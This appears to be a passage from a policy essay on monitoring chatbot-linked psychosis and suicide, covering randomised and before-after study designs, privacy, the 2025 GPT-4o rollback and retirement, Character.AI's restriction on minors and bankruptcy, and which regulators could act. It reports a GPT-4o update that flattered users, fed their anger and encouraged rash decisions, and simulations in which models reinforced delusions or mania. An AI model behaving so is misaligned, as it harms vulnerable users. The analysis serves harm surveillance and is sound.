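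Yearly totals can also hide a short-lived problem. The flattering GPT-4o update was live for about a week, so any harm it caused would not be visible in the total for 2025. Operators could fix this, and replace most of the assumptions, by publishing weekly counts from their own logs.

### Randomly assigned versions

Better counts would not show whether a chatbot caused the distress, but an operator could test this by randomly assigning users to two versions of its chatbot and comparing how often signs of psychosis appear in each group's logs. This has the same advantages as comparing reports about randomly assigned versions, and it also includes people who would never report a harm.

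A randomised study can compare two groups of users whose conversations all differ, because the groups only need to be alike on average. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls controlled comparison "impossible in the wild" because no two users have the same conversation, but this is true only of comparisons between individual conversations.

Such a study needs a great many users. Suppose a new version raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. With a perfect detector, the operator would need about 620,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of finding the difference. With the better detector in the table, false alarms would raise this to about 1.7 million per group. A small company could not run such a study, but OpenAI could run it with less than 0.4% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

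The detector's results can be misleading even in a randomised study. People may confide more in a warmer chatbot, so it could produce more alerts without making anyone more ill. Giving a follow-up questionnaire to a random sample of both groups, whether or not the detector had flagged them, would help to check this.

It would also be unethical for an operator to give people a version it suspects is harmful. It could instead give a random half of users a safer version a few weeks early, which delays the benefit for the rest but exposes nobody to a new risk. But this study would only compare two versions. To learn the effect of using a chatbot at all, researchers would have to ask some people to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did in their trial on loneliness.

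### The same users before and after an update

An operator that has already released an update to everyone can compare each user's conversations before and after the update. This removes the effect of anything about a person that stays the same, such as age, genetic risk or a past episode of psychosis.

Only people who show signs in one period but not the other are informative. Suppose 400 users show signs only in the month before an update and 500 only in the month after. If the update made no difference, about 450 of these 900 people should be in each group, with a standard deviation of 15. The observed 500 is more than three standard deviations higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

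Other changes over time are harder to rule out. A news story may prompt people to test their delusions on the chatbot, or students may sleep less during exams. People who dislike the update may leave, so the operator has no record of their second month. The operator also has to use the same detector for both periods, which means running its newest detector on old conversations, if it has kept them. Releasing the update in different countries in different weeks would help rule out such explanations.

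An update gives stronger evidence if the operator later withdraws it, much as a drug does when a patient stops taking it. If a sign of harm rose during the week of the GPT-4o update and fell again afterwards, there would be few plausible explanations other than the update. A week is probably too short for most delusions to develop, but long enough to see whether people stayed up later or the chatbot endorsed more odd ideas.

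OpenAI has published some comparisons of ChatGPT versions in ordinary use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using AI models to search conversations in which the user's mood had worsened for anything ChatGPT had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. The AI models also detected known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being given a list of faults to look for. The method is useful for finding harms that nobody predicted, but Sheahan does not mention random assignment, so the people using each version may have differed. Selecting conversations by worsening mood could also miss mania, because someone in a manic episode may grow happier as the chatbot praises each new plan.

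### Chat logs linked to health records

With users' consent, researchers could link chat logs to medical records and see who was later diagnosed or hospitalized. They could then identify cases without relying on what people told the chatbot. This would exclude a novelist writing about paranoia but include a patient who hid her delusions from the chatbot, if a doctor diagnosed them. The logs would also show how patients used the chatbot, even if no clinician had asked about it or written it down.

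Sentinel offers a way to link chatbot logs to health records without building one large database. Operators and health systems could each keep their own records, match consenting people through coded identifiers and release only the combined results. Sentinel can already link its data to outside registries, including death registries.

The main practical problem is recruiting enough volunteers. At the pooled rate of 27 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, about 27 of 100,000 volunteers would fall ill in a normal year. If a tenth of the volunteers were heavy users, about three of those cases would be among them, and chance could easily explain a rise to five or six. With a million volunteers, there would be about 27 cases among heavy users, and a doubling to 54 would be hard to miss. Researchers who cannot recruit so many could start with patients at early psychosis clinics and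 compare them with similar people without psychosis. The planned study in San Francisco and Stanford also starts with patients.

Requiring consent introduces its own bias, because someone who believes that doctors are part of a conspiracy is unlikely to share medical records. The study could therefore lose the people it most needs to study. Linking company logs to health records also would not settle whether heavy use is a cause or an early symptom, because many people have symptoms for months before their first diagnosis.

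No operator appears to have published a study that uses any of these three designs to measure psychosis or suicide. Monitoring is weak even for chatbots built for mental health care, whose developers have more reason to look for harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of such products and found that few monitored adverse events systematically.

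### Privacy and independent access

Removing names does not make mental health conversations anonymous. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) estimates that a single exchange revealed 33% of a user's personal profile on average, by a conservative measure. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health. Someone who obtained a log without names might therefore work out who wrote it, and the harm would be greater if the log were linked to medical records.

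This is a strong argument for copying Sentinel, which sends the program to the organizations that hold the records, so the records stay where they are. But Sentinel's insurers and hospitals did not make the drugs they help to study, whereas an operator would be measuring its own product and could return a low count by using a poor detector or leaving out some users. A regulator would need the power to check the work, for example by sending the operator test conversations with known answers or having independent clinicians read a random sample on the operator's premises.

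The regulator should also set the definitions. An operator that started counting only explicit delusions could report a large improvement even though its users were no better off. When researchers learn more and a definition has to change, the operator should publish figures under both versions for several months.

For an evaluation published in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised data on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used the data to make its 157 simulated users more realistic, and released a privacy-protecting dataset and a template of its agreements with the companies. In its simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The evaluation shows that companies can share useful data without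 releasing raw conversations, but it measured replies to simulated users, not effects on real ones.

Researchers without such agreements must rely mainly on public collections and on logs that users donate. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project had gathered almost 450 stories by June 2026. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington State's chatbot law, told Mills Rodrigo that he wanted more data transparency from the large companies. Adam's Law as passed does not guarantee researchers any such transparency, and a company that gives access under a voluntary agreement can decline to renew it after an unfavourable result.

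## What should happen once a harm is confirmed?

When a regulator concludes that a medicine causes harm, it can have the manufacturer write to doctors, change the label, restrict who receives the drug, suspend sales or end them. It rarely starts by taking the drug off the market. Each successive step protects more people from the harm but deprives more people of the benefit. Sales can also resume after a suspension. In February 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, suspended sales after patients developed a rare brain infection. The FDA let it return in 2006 under a programme that enrols every patient and monitors them for the infection.

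| Response in medicine | Chatbot counterpart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Letter to clinicians** | Notice to users | Telling users that an update made the chatbot too agreeable |
| **Label change** | Changed default | Switching long-term memory off unless the user turns it on |
| **Restricted programme** | Feature limit | Ending open-ended chat for minors |
| **Suspension** | Rollback | Returning to last week's version |
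| **Withdrawal** | Retirement | Removing a model permanently |

These pairs match only roughly. A changed default takes effect whether or not the user notices, unlike a label, which works only if someone reads it. A rollback is milder than a suspension because people still have a working chatbot.

### GPT-4o, from rollback to retirement

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. The dates below come from OpenAI's own accounts, except those for August and September 2025, which come from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

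| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| **24–25 April 2025** | Released an update to GPT-4o without announcing it |
| **27 April** | Changed the system prompt late at night to reduce the flattery |
| **28–29 April** | Returned to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| **7 August** | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restored it after protests |
| **September** | Confirmed that it moved some sensitive conversations to other models, whichever one the user had chosen |
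| **29 January 2026** | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in two weeks |
| **13 February** | Retired it from ChatGPT |
| **3 April** | Ended the last access for business and education customers |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably rewarded agreement. The updated model flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

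OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. It later admitted that launching it was the wrong decision.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, it said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably several hundred thousand people. OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure.

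The retirement also applied only to ChatGPT. Other companies could still build products on GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface (API). This access is due to end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A drug company that withdrew a medicine for safety reasons would not normally keep supplying it to other sellers for 11 months.

### What surveillance would have sped up

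A reporting system would have done little to speed up the April rollback. OpenAI began the rollback three days after completing the release, but a delusion can take weeks to develop, and a report takes longer still. Social media complaints about the chatbot's flattery arrived faster than any official form could have.

Monitoring logs could have helped before the release. In its small trial of the update, OpenAI measured whether users liked the new version but did not adequately measure how much it flattered them, much like a drug company that records patients' satisfaction but ignores side effects.

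Reports would have been more useful for the slower harm. By spring 2025, people on Reddit were discussing psychosis that they blamed on ChatGPT, months before OpenAI described new safeguards in October. If those accounts had reached an office with clinicians, the clinicians could have begun reading transcripts by early summer. A notice to users and less flattering default behavior from the chatbot might have come months sooner.

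It is less clear that surveillance would have led to GPT-4o being retired sooner. In Transluce's simulations, GPT-4o reinforced delusions far more often than the newest models did, but nobody has shown that it made more people ill. A regulator would have needed a comparison of harm across versions to justify withdrawing it on safety grounds.

### What users said they lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business. Another wrote that it "saved me from anxiety and depression".

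Some people objected mainly to having no choice. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts.

Wu followed the hashtag until March 2026, collected 61,846 posts, and used a language model to sort them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, users kept their old conversations, but a newer model would answer if they continued them.

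These posts show what people valued, but not how often removing the model caused harm. They came from people who cared enough to post under a campaign's hashtag, and neither researcher measured anyone's health before and after the removal. Some people may have slept better without the model and never posted about it.

Attachment to a model can also be a reason to remove it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers it a safety concern when a model's users become attached enough to fight its removal. But suddenly losing something can hurt a person even if they would be better off without it. Doctors reduce long-term doses of some sedatives gradually, even when the drug is doing harm, because stopping abruptly can cause seizures.

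Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Medicine has a precedent for continued access. The maker of the heartburn drug cisapride stopped selling it in the United States in 2000 but kept a limited programme for patients with no good alternative. Continued access to a harmful chatbot is riskier, because the people who want it most may be those it harms. Longer notice and a readable archive would be safer.

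Some campaigners now want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Publishing them would make a full withdrawal impossible, since anyone with a copy could run the model without OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring.

### Character.AI's restriction on minors

Character.AI gradually withdrew open-ended chat with its characters from users under 18. In October 2025 it announced that their access would end by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit them to two hours a day, then lower the limit over the following weeks. The company also introduced a new age-checking system and planned to let teenagers keep using its characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories.

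Character.AI appears to have acted without a regulator's order. Its announcement came a year after the family of Sewell Setzer III sued over his death. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that the company introduced earlier protections on the day of that lawsuit. This timing suggests legal pressure mattered, although the company may already have been working on the changes.

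The evidence would not have met the FDA's test for contraindicating Character.AI in minors, but a company may restrict access as a precaution. Teenagers also lost less than they would have from a ban on a general-purpose chatbot, because they use Character.AI mainly for role-play and could get homework help elsewhere. A regulator would want to know whether they then slept more and spent more time with friends, or moved to a less careful service. Character.AI could have partly answered this by ending chat two weeks earlier for a randomly chosen half of them and surveying both groups.

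### Who keeps the records when an operator fails?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its users' conversations went up for sale with the rest of the business. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. The data included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and the risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. An investigator would call these safety records, but they also contain very private information that a stranger could buy.

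Forty-two attorneys general objected to the Character.ai sale. Most had already set nine conditions for any buyer. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found none of them in the draft contract.

The company named a winning bidder for the platform on 2 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer will receive adults' data so that adults can keep using their accounts, but it will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The court had not approved the sale as of 5 December.

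Keeping minors' data from the buyer protects their privacy, but Character.AI did not say in its announcement who would hold the data or whether it would be deleted. If the company deletes it, researchers will lose the chance to study how the chats affected the teenagers it later excluded. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court has a privacy ombudsman. But a bankruptcy ombudsman advises on the sale of personal data and has no duty to preserve evidence of harm.

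Drug regulators largely avoid this problem because manufacturers have already sent them the serious reports. A company that takes over a drug must take over its safety records too. Chatbot operators could likewise send reports and version records to a regulator as they go. If an operator failed, an independent custodian could hold the conversations the operator had flagged and release them only with the user's consent or a court order.

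### Who could order each step?

Operators can take any of the five steps themselves. Other bodies have narrower powers.

| Body | What it could order | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **FDA** | Any step up to a recall, for a medical device | It has mostly left general-purpose chatbots alone |
| **Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** | Notices, changed practices and sometimes destruction of a model | It has to show that the company broke consumer or privacy law |
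| **State legislatures** | Notices, defaults and feature limits | They act too slowly to deal with one faulty version |
| **State attorneys general** | Nothing directly, but they can ask a court for an order | They have to prove a breach of existing law |
| **European Commission** | Restriction or withdrawal of the most capable models | It needs serious concern about a risk across the EU |
| **European data protection authorities** | A halt to data processing, and possibly deletion of a model | They can act only on breaches of data law |

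The FDA can order the recall of a dangerous device, but for most drugs it can only ask the manufacturer to recall them. If it treated a chatbot as a device, it would have more direct power over the chatbot than over most medicines. The American Medical Association wants Congress to clarify when AI tools count as devices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*.

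Some of the most forceful orders so far have come under data law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Jones describes a 2022 case in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any models it had built with data its Kurbo programme collected from young children. Neither order required proof that a product had made anyone ill, so both would be poor precedents for acting on a confirmed psychiatric harm.

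No US agency has clear authority to order an emergency rollback of a general-purpose chatbot. A court could order one, but someone would first have to bring a case and identify the faulty version.

### Fixes that reach everyone within hours

Bayer stopped selling cerivastatin but could not remove the tablets patients already had at home. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced its April update for everyone in about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

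Returning a chatbot to its previous version is fast and easy to reverse, so a regulator can justify it with less evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update makes 20 people a day seriously ill, and an investigation will take 30 days. If the update stays in use, the expected number of people who fall seriously ill during the investigation is 0.1 × 20 × 30, or 60. If the previous version works almost as well, users lose little by going back to it for a month, so the regulator should not wait for proof. A 10% chance of the same harm might not justify suspending a drug if patients would go untreated, or permanently retiring a model that people depend on.

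A bad fix can quickly reach every user. For example, a new safeguard might make the chatbot end the conversation whenever someone mentioned suicide. If that harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 5,000 of 500 million, perhaps before anyone reported a problem. Going back to an earlier version is usually safer than writing a new fix, because the operator already knows how that version behaves. Operators should try new fixes on a small random share of users first, unless the delay is clearly more dangerous.

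Fast fixes can also hide a harm. If an operator corrects a fault overnight without announcing it, a psychiatrist who sees a patient a month later has no reason to suspect the fault, and investigators may be unable to test the faulty version. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates. A law could go further and require operators to report safety fixes to a regulator within a day and to keep withdrawn versions for testing.

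An official with emergency powers to change ChatGPT's behaviour within hours might also use them to influence what people read about an election. Emergency orders should therefore be public and expire after a few weeks unless a court extends them.

### Should reports be shielded from lawsuits?

Operators and their staff may report less if families can use every report against them in court. The limited immunity in aviation reporting, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, protects only against a regulator's penalties and does not stop an injured passenger from suing an airline.

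The main argument against a shield is that lawsuits have revealed much of what the public knows about chatbot harms. Court complaints have made transcripts public, and Bayer's early reports on cerivastatin also emerged in litigation. With a complete shield, an operator could keep damaging facts from a family by putting them in a report.

US law on medical errors offers a compromise. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to share their analyses of mistakes with patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot use those analyses in a lawsuit. This protection does not cover the patient's medical record. A chatbot law could similarly protect an operator's analysis and its staff's reports of near misses, while conversations, version records and the dates of complaints would remain available to courts. The law could also state that a report is not an admission that the chatbot caused the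 harm. Drug companies may include a similar statement in their reports to the FDA.

### Should raw reports be public?

Unless outsiders can read the reports, they cannot tell whether the regulator or the operator has ignored a pattern. Public complaints seem to have helped cause the April rollback. The FDA now publishes drug reports in real time.

But a full account of a delusion can identify the patient, and public data would make it easy to produce poor statistical studies. Organised campaigns can also skew reports about chatbots. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts. If half of those users reported that losing GPT-4o had harmed them, they would send over 3,000 reports, compared with the 185 usable ones that Morrin and colleagues had from the Human Line Project. The reports might be sincere, but a live public count would favour whichever group organised best.

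A report might also contain a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues recommend warning those who can fix a specific vulnerability before publishing its details.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish coded counts every month, broken down by model version and type of reporter. Approved researchers could read the full accounts in confidence.

### Who should run the scheme?

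A drug regulator already employs people who can judge whether a product contributed to an illness. However, it has less experience with language models and may have no authority over a product that nobody sells as a treatment. It might also come to treat ordinary sadness or eccentric beliefs as side effects.

A consumer agency such as the FTC can act on products that have no medical purpose, and it has long experience with technology companies. But it has few clinicians, and it usually brings cases against individual companies for breaking the law. That approach suits deceptive advertising better than a harm that every chatbot causes and no law forbids.

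A new body could hire clinicians and engineers, but it would need legislation, money and probably several years to become effective. It would also add another place to send reports, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that fragmented systems can make people tired of reporting.

Dividing the work between existing agencies seems the best option for now. The drug regulator could collect reports and assess cases, with a new power to demand records from any chatbot operator, and the consumer agency could enforce the response. Because each agency could otherwise wait for the other, the law should set a deadline for the consumer agency to act on each confirmed harm or publish why it did not.
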